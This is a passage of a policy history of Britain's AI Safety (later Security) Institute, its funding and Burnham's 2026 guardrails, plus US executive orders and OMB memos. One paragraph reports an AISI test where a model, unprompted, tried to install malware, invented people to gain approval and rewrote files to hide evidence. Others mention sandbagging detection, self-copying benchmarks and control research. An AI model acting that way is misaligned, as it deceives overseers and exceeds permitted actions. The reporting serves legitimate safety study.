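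Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told The Independent that the government was explicitly cutting bias out of AISI's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased automated systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

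The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about the military. In its statement, Khlaaf (2025) focused on AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She argued that frontier models have security flaws of their own and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data from them. She feared that superficial tests would clear such models for defence work before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators "insulated from industry partnerships". That demand also applies to the Anthropic agreement, which her statement does not mention.

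Birtwistle had the stronger case on the facts. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, and it had not replied by the time the article appeared. Kyle later named two programmes, but as he described them, neither involves testing frontier models for bias. Khlaaf's fear is harder to assess because much of AISI's work with the security services is secret.

### Whether the work changed

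Ministers described the change in two ways. The government's announcement, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), called the institute "revitalised", but Kyle said that the work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth, by then AISI's chair, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start.

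On bias, this was untrue of the institute's remit but probably close to true of its work. Sunak had named bias as one of its subjects, and AISI had invited grant applications on it. But in November 2024, three months before the renaming, Ilott and Leung listed AISI's main areas of testing as cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society, without mentioning bias. Kyle seems to have removed a subject that AISI was doing little work on, though his decision also made it less likely that AISI would do more.

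Meyer suspected a larger cut, writing that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". AISI's later work contradicts this. Within three weeks, it opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000. In SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, Hogarth gave human oversight of autonomous systems as an example of what the fund could support.

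A larger programme, the Alignment Project, followed. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million each for research into making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The project's advisers include Yoshua Bengio, who leads the international safety report. In a ministerial written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that by March 2026 the project was distributing up to £27 million from a group of funders. Narayan also confirmed that AISI was studying abilities that could help AI systems evade human control, and how prone models are to act against their instructions.

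Beaumont, who had taken over as director, reported that AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 and had built a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself. It was also trying out ways to detect "sandbagging", when a model hides its abilities during a test. One of its free software tools, ControlArena, supports experiments on controlling an AI system even if its aims are somewhat wrong. In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing.

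Kyle had dropped a narrower set of subjects than the phrase "social harms" suggests, and some of the research on social effects also survived. AISI ran an experiment on AI and political persuasion with over 76,000 participants and published it in *Science*. Chris Summerfield, whom it had hired in early 2024 to lead work on societal impacts, was still its research director in June 2026.

In 2026 the institute's testing leaned towards cybersecurity, consistent with its new name. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, The New York Times reported. AISI published its findings six days later. In the following weeks, it found that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network far faster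 than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. It later tested two more Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a minister told the House of Lords, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Following Kyle's instruction to test open models, the AI Security Institute compared two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on hacking tasks. The open models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A shrinking gap matters for safety because a company can restrict a closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

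In August 2026 Eastern Eye reported a test that involved both security and loss-of-control risks. Without being told to, a model tried to install malicious software, invented people to win approval for its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. AISI said it had never seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly in its tests without prompting.

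All this is good evidence that AISI kept working on loss of control, but weaker evidence of how it divided its staff between that subject and crime. None of this gave AISI power over the companies, which decide what to do about the flaws it reports to them. AISI's access is also limited. The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, although AISI's website refers to "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches.

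### The summits lose the word "safety"

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, six weeks before the British election. It produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Ilott and Leung add that 28 governments and other partners agreed that models should not have certain abilities, such as helping to make chemical weapons or escaping human oversight, without suitable safeguards. The governments and their partners left the exact thresholds for later. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Seoul Declaration.

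The network of national institutes also started in Seoul. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it with ten initial members: the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Their experts first met in San Francisco that November to work on how to measure the risks of advanced models. By then AISI and its American counterpart had run several joint tests.

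France called the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the closing declaration, while China signed. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come "to talk about AI safety". American officials disliked the references to international governance, and many observers thought the language about inclusion had made it impossible for Donald Trump's administration to sign. The British government, by contrast, said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

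Meyer read Britain's refusal to sign the declaration and the renaming of AISI, which came days apart, as signs that Britain was aligning itself with Trump. The timing fits, and the British government had good reason to want good relations with Washington. But Britain said it refused because the declaration did too little on security. Its later conduct gives that explanation some support, since it kept funding the tests and research that Vance's speech had treated as outdated.

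By this time many of the people who had started the process were out of office. Sunak had lost the 2024 election, and Joe Biden and Raimondo had left in January 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, announced her departure early the next month, as Fortune (2025) reported. The American institute had no part in the Paris summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and the Trump administration remade it later that year. By contrast, Hogarth and Leung were both still at AISI in mid-2026, which helps to explain why its research changed so little.

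The summits' subject would probably have broadened, however, whoever had won the elections in Britain and America. Emmanuel Macron was president of France during both the Bletchley summit and the one he hosted in Paris, and Ilott and Leung were already using the name "AI Action Summit" two months before Trump took office. India, where Narendra Modi had also stayed in power, hosted the fourth meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. Hosts choose the themes, and both France and India wanted an AI industry and wider use of the technology.

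The institutes' network also dropped "safety" from its name, and by the end of 2025 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont described the change as a commitment to "rigorous, evidence-driven approaches". A government hostile to talk of AI safety could accept the new name more easily, although Beaumont did not give that as a reason.

### Did money move from safety to adoption?

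In cash terms, AISI's budget rose from perhaps £50 million a year to £66 million and then stayed roughly level, at least up to July 2026. If safety and public-sector adoption had been competing for the same funds, the budget should have fallen as spending on digital services rose. The budget therefore does not show that adoption gained at the expense of safety, although the sharp turn that AEI saw under Starmer suggests that it did.

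The sums are also too unequal for such a transfer to have been worthwhile. In the 2025 spending review, Reeves gave £1.9 billion to digital priorities shared across government, of which £1.2 billion was new. The money pays for a government app, AI tools for public servants and the replacement of old computer systems, among other things. The table converts this and other sums into years of AISI's budget at the 2025–26 rate. The figure for health service technology comes from techUK's *Spending Review 2025*.

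| Item | Amount | Years of AISI funding at £66 million |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's own allocation in the 2025 spending review | £240 million | almost 4 |
| Sovereign AI Unit, for British AI companies | up to £500 million | almost 8 |
| New Edinburgh supercomputer | up to £750 million | 11 |
| Computing projects cancelled in August 2024 | £1.3 billion | 20 |
| Digital priorities across government | £1.9 billion | 29 |
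| NHS technology and transformation, by 2028–29 | £10 billion | about 150 |

Closing AISI would do little for a chancellor looking for savings. If Labour had closed it in 2025 and given all its money to the cross-government digital programme, the programme would have grown by about a tenth over three years. Ordinary changes in DSIT's budget are far larger than AISI's funding. Horton (2026), in *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform*, reported that the department's capital budget would rise by £722.9 million in 2026–27, roughly eleven times what AISI receives.

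The cancelled computing projects are a partial exception, because safety researchers need computers too. According to its website, AISI has been promised priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing through the AI Research Resource and the exascale programme. The government cut both in August 2024, so for some months AISI's promised access included machines that no one planned to build. But the cuts hurt all computing research, and the money did not go to public services.

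AISI's budget stayed level while spending on AI adoption grew quickly, so its share of the government's effort on AI shrank. The abilities it tests for were also growing quickly, and one could reasonably argue that its budget should have grown as fast. That would be a criticism of the government's priorities, and closing a few pilot projects in public services would have paid for the increase.

Ministers' attention does seem to have shifted, judging by how they justified their spending. When the UK government launched AISI's £5 million research fund in March 2025, it said the research would raise public confidence in AI and so increase its adoption. Sunak had presented safety as a duty in its own right, while Labour increasingly treated it as a condition for growth. The change had limits, however, as Leung advised Starmer on AI while serving as AISI's chief technology officer.

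Parliamentary answers show the promise of legislation fading in stages during 2025. Ministers still held to it in January, but by the end of March, when an MP asked about regulatory powers for AISI, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that they were "continuing to refine" their proposals. In July another MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, which had been the Conservatives' position. When a peer raised binding powers again in October, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, began by describing the institute's research.

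AISI's leaders had wanted the law. Ilott and Leung called a statutory footing "a critical step" towards the power and independence the institute would need in the long term. It would have replaced an understanding reached in Downing Street with a clear duty on companies. Judging by the American record on agencies created by statute, it would also have made the institute harder to close or absorb. Without a statutory footing, AISI was still a directorate of DSIT in July 2026, when a new prime minister broke up the department.

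## Britain in 2026: a new prime minister returns to AI safety

Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Both men belong to Labour and there was no general election, so Burnham inherited the 2024 manifesto and its unfulfilled promise of binding rules for frontier AI developers. His stated priorities were the cost of living, more power for the regions and the funding of social care (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). AI was not among them, but on 30 November he warned MPs that it might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

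### Breaking up the technology department

On 20 July, while appointing his first cabinet, Burnham abolished DSIT. The table shows where its main work on AI and digital services went, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), City AM's Saskia Koopman, and Government Digital Service co-founder Tom Loosemore, whom Ball cites.

| Work | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, public-sector adoption and AISI | Cabinet Office |
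| A new AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which joins Downing Street to the core of the Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service, the incubator for AI, online safety | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Science policy, research funding, the Sovereign AI Fund | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

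Burnham also scrapped the government's digital identity scheme. Starmer had already given up on making it compulsory but was still introducing it across public services. Downing Street said the money saved would help pay for a tax cut on electricity bills. Darren Jones, a former minister, then revealed that the government had never costed the scheme, so it is unclear how much cancelling it would save. As with the Edinburgh supercomputer in 2024, a new prime minister found it easy to cancel a project that his predecessor had announced but not fully budgeted for.

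Ministers defended the reorganisation with two arguments that are in tension. Angela Smith, the government's leader in the House of Lords, said the government was spreading technology and innovation across departments because they "are not separate sectors of our economy". The Cabinet Office, however, wanted AI strategy, AI adoption and AISI together at the centre, citing the urgency of transforming public services. Burnham also promoted Kanishka Narayan, a junior AI minister under Starmer, to a post shared between the Cabinet Office and the business department, with the right to attend Cabinet.

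Critics objected to both the disruption and the design of the reorganisation. In the Lords, one peer called it a "phenomenal waste of time" and another warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI" (Koopman, 2026, *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). Peers also pressed ministers on funding (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told Koopman that science and AI would not "get a look-in" at a business department also dealing with steel and workers' rights. This is a fair worry about research funding, but less so about AI strategy and AISI, which went elsewhere.

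Ball's own objection was that Burnham had spread AI policy so thinly that nobody might be able to grasp it. It was unclear how much of the work Narayan would oversee day to day. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, expected grand plans for digital public services to recede while the culture department worked on online safety and the business department looked for foreign investment. She thought this might not be a bad thing after six breathless years. Not everyone regretted losing DSIT. Gavin Freeguard, founder of the think tank State of the Future, listed the department's low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress in important areas.

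On the evidence so far, the reorganisation strengthened AISI's position and weakened efforts to adopt AI across government. AISI now sits in the prime minister's part of government. The Cabinet Office leads on adoption, but the Government Digital Service and the AI incubator, which build services and tools for other departments, answer to the culture department. In its early years the Digital Service could overrule reluctant departments because it had the Cabinet Office behind it, Ball writes, whereas the culture department has little such authority. That authority is needed for the hardest step in Matt Clifford's 2025 plan, which was to spread successful pilots beyond the bodies that ran them.

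The decision may have had little to do with AI. People familiar with the discussions told Koopman that it began inside the Cabinet Office, and Johnson attributed it to the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. According to Johnson, officials at the centre of government had resented losing their digital teams to DSIT in 2024. But the Digital Service went to the culture department, so they did not get those teams back.

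### The shift begins in September

In July the new government still presented AI mainly as an opportunity. The Cabinet Office asked the AI Taskforce to unlock AI's potential for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", and did not mention risk.

By then some parliamentarians wanted far more than the 2024 manifesto had offered. One wrote for PoliticsHome about tabling a bill in September to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, arguing that nobody could control it. In early September, after AI researchers publicly warned of catastrophe, Darren Jones wrote to Burnham to ask for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain had the best-funded AI security institute in the world.

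Later that month Burnham took up part of the argument at the United Nations. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, and promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Burnham was careful not to break with Washington, and *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and defence in the same speech.

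At that point Britain's actions lagged behind the speech. Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration that called for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory steps before companies release new models, according to Wingate (2026) in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. On domestic law, Narayan (2026) told the chair of a Commons committee on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which ruled nothing in or out. Two weeks later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

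### What the Budget paid for

John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, announced most of the AI funding package on 24 October and the rest in his Budget four days later. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office described the package as "another £500 million" for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

That description had no breakdown, but one can nearly reconstruct the sum from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*.

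| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100 million), plus surveillance and medicines for dangerous pathogens |
| AISI | £120 million | Testing of new models, research, technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
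| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI agents that escape their controls |
| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Hospitals, schools, councils |
| Total | £479 million | |

The total rounds to £500 million only if it includes the biosecurity money, which the Prime Minister's Office did not mention. Without that money, the items add up to £314 million.

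AISI therefore gets about a quarter of the sum. AISI and the unit for rogue agents, which addresses loss of control most directly, together get a third. Another third goes to cyber defence, much of which would be worth buying even if no AI system ever misbehaved, because ordinary criminals also attack hospitals. The final third, for biosecurity, is partly related to AI. AI may help people make pathogens, but the laboratory is meant to detect biological threats from any source.

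Even so, £120 million is a large increase for AISI. If it covers the same years as the £240 million from the 2025 spending review, AISI's budget will rise by half. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the annual budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million, an eighth of the British figure.

Healey also gave another £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies, and £10 million a year to research on how AI will change jobs. City AM valued the whole package at more than £700 million. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This arrangement deserves some caution because the government will rely on donations from companies whose products AISI tests, although the laboratory and AISI are separate.

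### What Parliament asked for

Two parliamentary committees called for new law that autumn, for different reasons. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress, for example when prison authorities profile inmates with tools that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It also wanted to stop large developers from passing liability to the smaller organisations that use their systems. Such a bill would be much broader than the one Labour promised in 2024, and would cover the kinds of harm that Peter Kyle told AISI to leave aside.

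The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier AI. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs it, and seven of its eleven members are Labour. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

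The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The committee praised AISI but objected that it still depends on AI companies' goodwill, which does not guarantee early access to models or action when AISI and a company disagree about a danger.

The report lists ten gaps in British law and policy. Before a model is released, no British law requires its developer to give AISI access, prove that the model is safe, or control how the developer's own staff use it. Developers have no general duty to report incidents, and ministers have no power to halt a release. The committee also asked for stronger safeguards before companies release models that they cannot later recall, better protection for whistleblowers, and clear rules on who pays for harm.

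The committee proposed combining five approaches because it did not think any single law would be enough. These were targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The committee accepted that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction, but did not treat this as a reason to wait.

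### 30 November

Burnham gave his warning to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. The session began with a discussion of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions. The attack had come to light three days earlier, on Friday 27 November. Officials had taken services offline, so people could not make or update claims online, but payments continued and there was no evidence of stolen data. According to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature" of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. The investigation had just begun, and nobody had established who was responsible.

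Byrne then asked about companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham replied by reading from a letter he had received the day before. The AI Security Institute (2026) published the four-page letter that afternoon at Burnham's request. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, had signed it.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They did not know whether AI could eventually achieve recursive self-improvement, building better AI without any human involvement. They believed AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain". Their letter said current safety methods have "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,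 calls for global action*, 2026). They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self, *Burnham*, 2026).

The last point is the most important for policy. If proof will arrive only after the acceleration has started, a government that waits for it will act too late. But a government that acts on a "highly uncertain" belief may impose burdens to prevent a danger that never comes. Burnham chose to act, though his actions have so far placed little burden on anyone.

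He proposed four "guardrails", on which he wanted governments to agree. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets them out:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies.
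- AI should be a force for good that benefits science and medicine, and should stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails would change what companies do if they became binding. They also match two of the gaps identified in the Commons report, and Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's. The first guardrail is a goal that nobody yet knows how to meet for much more capable systems. In its letter, AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for them. None of the four guardrails includes a power to stop a release, which the committee had wanted.

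Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will sign the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. Before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The need for a committee four months after the reorganisation lends some support to those who had called AI policy scattered, though such committees are a normal way to coordinate departments.

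*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham credits Rishi Sunak, a political opponent, with establishing the institute and calls it "a global asset". He did not mention Starmer in that answer. Praising Sunak does not fit a wish to look different from the Conservatives, but Burnham may still have wanted to look different from Starmer.

### Why the emphasis moved when it did

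Burnham's government changed course in stages. He called for global standards in September, Healey raised AISI's funding in October, and the November statement was the most urgent of a series, so any explanation of the change has to cover all three.

The attack on the DWP cannot have caused the first two, because it came after them. It did lead directly to an investigation, a review of lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. It also made the warning about AI easier to believe. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, although some of that rise may come from victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

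Faster progress in AI fits the dates better. Burnham told MPs that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". But Starmer's last King's Speech still contained no AI bill a month after Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, so progress alone does not explain the change of policy, and somebody also had to persuade ministers to respond.

AISI was well placed to do so, because ministers learn about frontier models largely through its tests, and since July it had worked in the prime minister's part of government instead of reporting through DSIT. The letter is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Cabinet Office officials wrote it the day before a major statement by Burnham, the head of their own government. He said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, so the letter may have supported a decision he had already made. The advice he received earlier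 in the autumn probably mattered more, but it is not public.

The AI companies were also pushing for intervention. On 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He told Byrne that he had heard from people in the AI companies that "intervention is needed". Companies may sincerely want rules that also bind their competitors, and they may prefer to help write those rules.

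Parliament applied constant pressure from September onwards. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, had asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still enough after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Burnham's guardrails resemble parts of the committee report published twelve days before he spoke, but he offered principles rather than the legal powers MPs had asked for. MPs probably had more influence on the topics he raised than on his decisions.

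Britain's upcoming G20 presidency best explains the timing. The government needed a theme for it, and Burnham said his position had changed while he was preparing for it. Had Starmer stayed, he would also have had the presidency and AISI's findings, and would quite possibly have made a similar speech. But he would have had to explain why his own government had let the frontier bill lapse, whereas Burnham could call for "a new conversation".

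There are simpler reasons why none of this happened in July. Burnham had taken office with other priorities, and the officials who might have prepared a new AI policy were changing departments. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he expected to get no work done before September or October.

### What is still only a promise

By early December 2026 Burnham's government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement first and dedicated legislation afterwards. One argument for this order is that a British law has limited force against companies based in California or Hangzhou, and common standards would be harder to escape. But if the bill has to wait for the Manchester summit, Labour will reach the end of 2027, more than three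 years after the election, without having kept its promise.

The compact may also fail. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers. Even if he signed, the compact might impose no more duties than the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. AISI's standards could still be useful, since companies and other governments can adopt them without a treaty.

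One relevant bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is making progress, but it deals with cyberattacks. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill does not yet cover government services. After the attack on the DWP, ministers promised only an amendment that commits them to review whether it should. The government also planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

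The adoption programme has survived all this. Burnham moved it to the centre of government, and the Cabinet Office described transforming public services as urgent. The July reorganisation and the October announcements did not cut the £1.9 billion that Rachel Reeves had set aside for shared digital priorities in 2025, nor did they give a figure for any increase. The £24 million for hospitals, schools and councils protects their existing systems and buys no new AI tools. The clearest loss for digital government was the identity scheme, whose money went to electricity bills. The Treasury presented the new security spending as a way to "help drive adoption across businesses and public services", much as Labour had justified AISI's research fund in 2025.

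## The United States after January 2025

Labour's promised law on frontier AI required Parliament to pass a bill, and after two years there was still no bill. Joe Biden imposed duties on American AI developers more quickly, through an executive order in October 2023 that used powers Congress had given presidents long before. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

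The Republicans had promised the revocation in their 2024 platform, and it took only a signature. Saving money is not a plausible motive, because receiving reports from companies costs a government little. The revocation is therefore a clearer example than anything in Britain of a new governing party doing what it had said it wanted to do.

### What Biden required

The main safety rules in Biden's order applied to "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The order's three examples of such threats were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

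Companies that were developing such a model, or planned to, had to keep the government informed about:

- their training plans and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response

Until the Commerce Department set more precise conditions, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, presumably because even a small specialised model of that kind can be dangerous. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ calculations a second also had to report their location and capacity. A cluster running at that speed would take about twelve days to reach the threshold for a general-purpose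 model, so officials could learn of a cluster before anyone had trained a frontier model on it.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require companies to report on their models. He did not require them to prove the models safe, so a company could still release a model after reporting alarming test results, though officials would at least have known about the danger.

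In the same order, Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing models, and the Energy Department to build tools for detecting nuclear, chemical and biological risks. He also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, to write rules for how agencies use AI.

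### Revoked in a day, reviewed for months

Revoking the order ended the reporting duties immediately. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to require regular reports, but had not finalized it. A final regulation would have stayed in force until officials repealed it, which takes longer than revoking an order.

Much of the rest survived the first day. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. Agencies had done a lot because Biden had set short deadlines. By July 2024, they had completed every action due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

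On 23 January Trump signed a second order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It started a review of existing AI policies, although Trump describes it in the opening section as revoking them. Three White House advisers were to examine everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. OMB had 60 days to revise Biden's two memoranda on federal AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

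Trump's stated reasons were competitiveness and ideology. He wanted to remove barriers to innovation, and he wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), a later order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, used stronger language, describing Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to reconcile with Biden's requirements, since sending reports to the Commerce Department had not visibly slowed any frontier developer.

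The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the first part recommends asking the public which regulations hold AI back, revising or repealing burdensome federal rules, and examining state rules that might interfere with the plan. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told Congress that he wanted regulation that "allows our artificial intelligence companies to grow and succeed".

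The plan did address severe risks. Its table of contents, reproduced on Chiang's personal website, includes sections on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks and on a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. The plan also recommended research into controlling AI systems and government tests of frontier models for national security risks. But these were recommendations to agencies, and none restored a duty on developers.

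### The rules for federal agencies

OMB replaced both of Biden's memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline. The first, on how agencies use AI, was M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024). Trump's replacement is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The table compares their main clauses.

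| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer in each agency | Required; at least grade 15 of the civil service scale in smaller agencies | Required; at least grade 14 in smaller agencies |
| Public AI strategy from each large agency | Within 365 days, including how AI projects meet equity and civil rights goals | Within 180 days, without the equity goals |
| Sharing AI code across government | Required, with four exceptions | Required, with the same four exceptions |
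| Releasing that code to the public | Required, with the same exceptions | Required "where practicable", with the same exceptions |
| Uses that need extra safeguards | Two groups, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | One group, "high-impact" |
| Tools that break the rules | Agencies may not use them | Agencies must stop using them until they comply |
| Yearly inventory of AI uses | Required | Required |
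| Preference for American products | None | Agencies should buy American where the law allows |

OMB plainly wrote the 2025 memorandum by editing the 2024 one, since both contain the same mistake. Both say agencies need not share code restricted by the "Export Asset Regulations", which do not exist. The 2024 drafters evidently meant the Export Administration Regulations.

The tone of OMB's AI guidance to agencies changed more than its structure. Under Biden, OMB encouraged agencies to use AI against food insecurity and climate change and to seek "equitable outcomes". Under Trump, it told them to be "forward-leaning" and cut bureaucracy. The federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, explained in a White House statement (2025) that agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

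For the people affected by government decisions, the safeguards on high-impact uses matter most. These are cases where an AI system's output is a main basis for a decision with serious consequences, such as whether someone receives a benefit. In the 2023 order Biden had listed six practices for OMB to consider requiring:

- consulting the public
- checking the quality of the data
- assessing and reducing discrimination
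- telling people that the agency is using AI
- monitoring the system after launch
- letting people take an adverse decision to a human

Under M-25-21, agencies must still test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects and whether the data are good enough, monitor it, train its operators and make sure humans can intervene. People can still appeal to a human, and agencies should seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies must also get an independent review of a high-impact use before an official accepts the risk.

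M-25-21 dropped two of the six practices. Agencies no longer have a specific duty to look for and reduce discrimination by an AI system, although the memo still refers in general terms to mitigating unlawful discrimination. They also no longer have to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. This weakens the remaining safeguard of human review, because people who don't know that AI helped to refuse their claim have less reason to ask for one. People also lost the right to opt out of some AI decisions and have a human decide instead.

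Under M-24-10, Chief AI Officers could already exempt individual applications from parts of the safeguards. Waivers for high-impact uses are therefore not new, although the National Law Review lists them among the main differences in the new memoranda.

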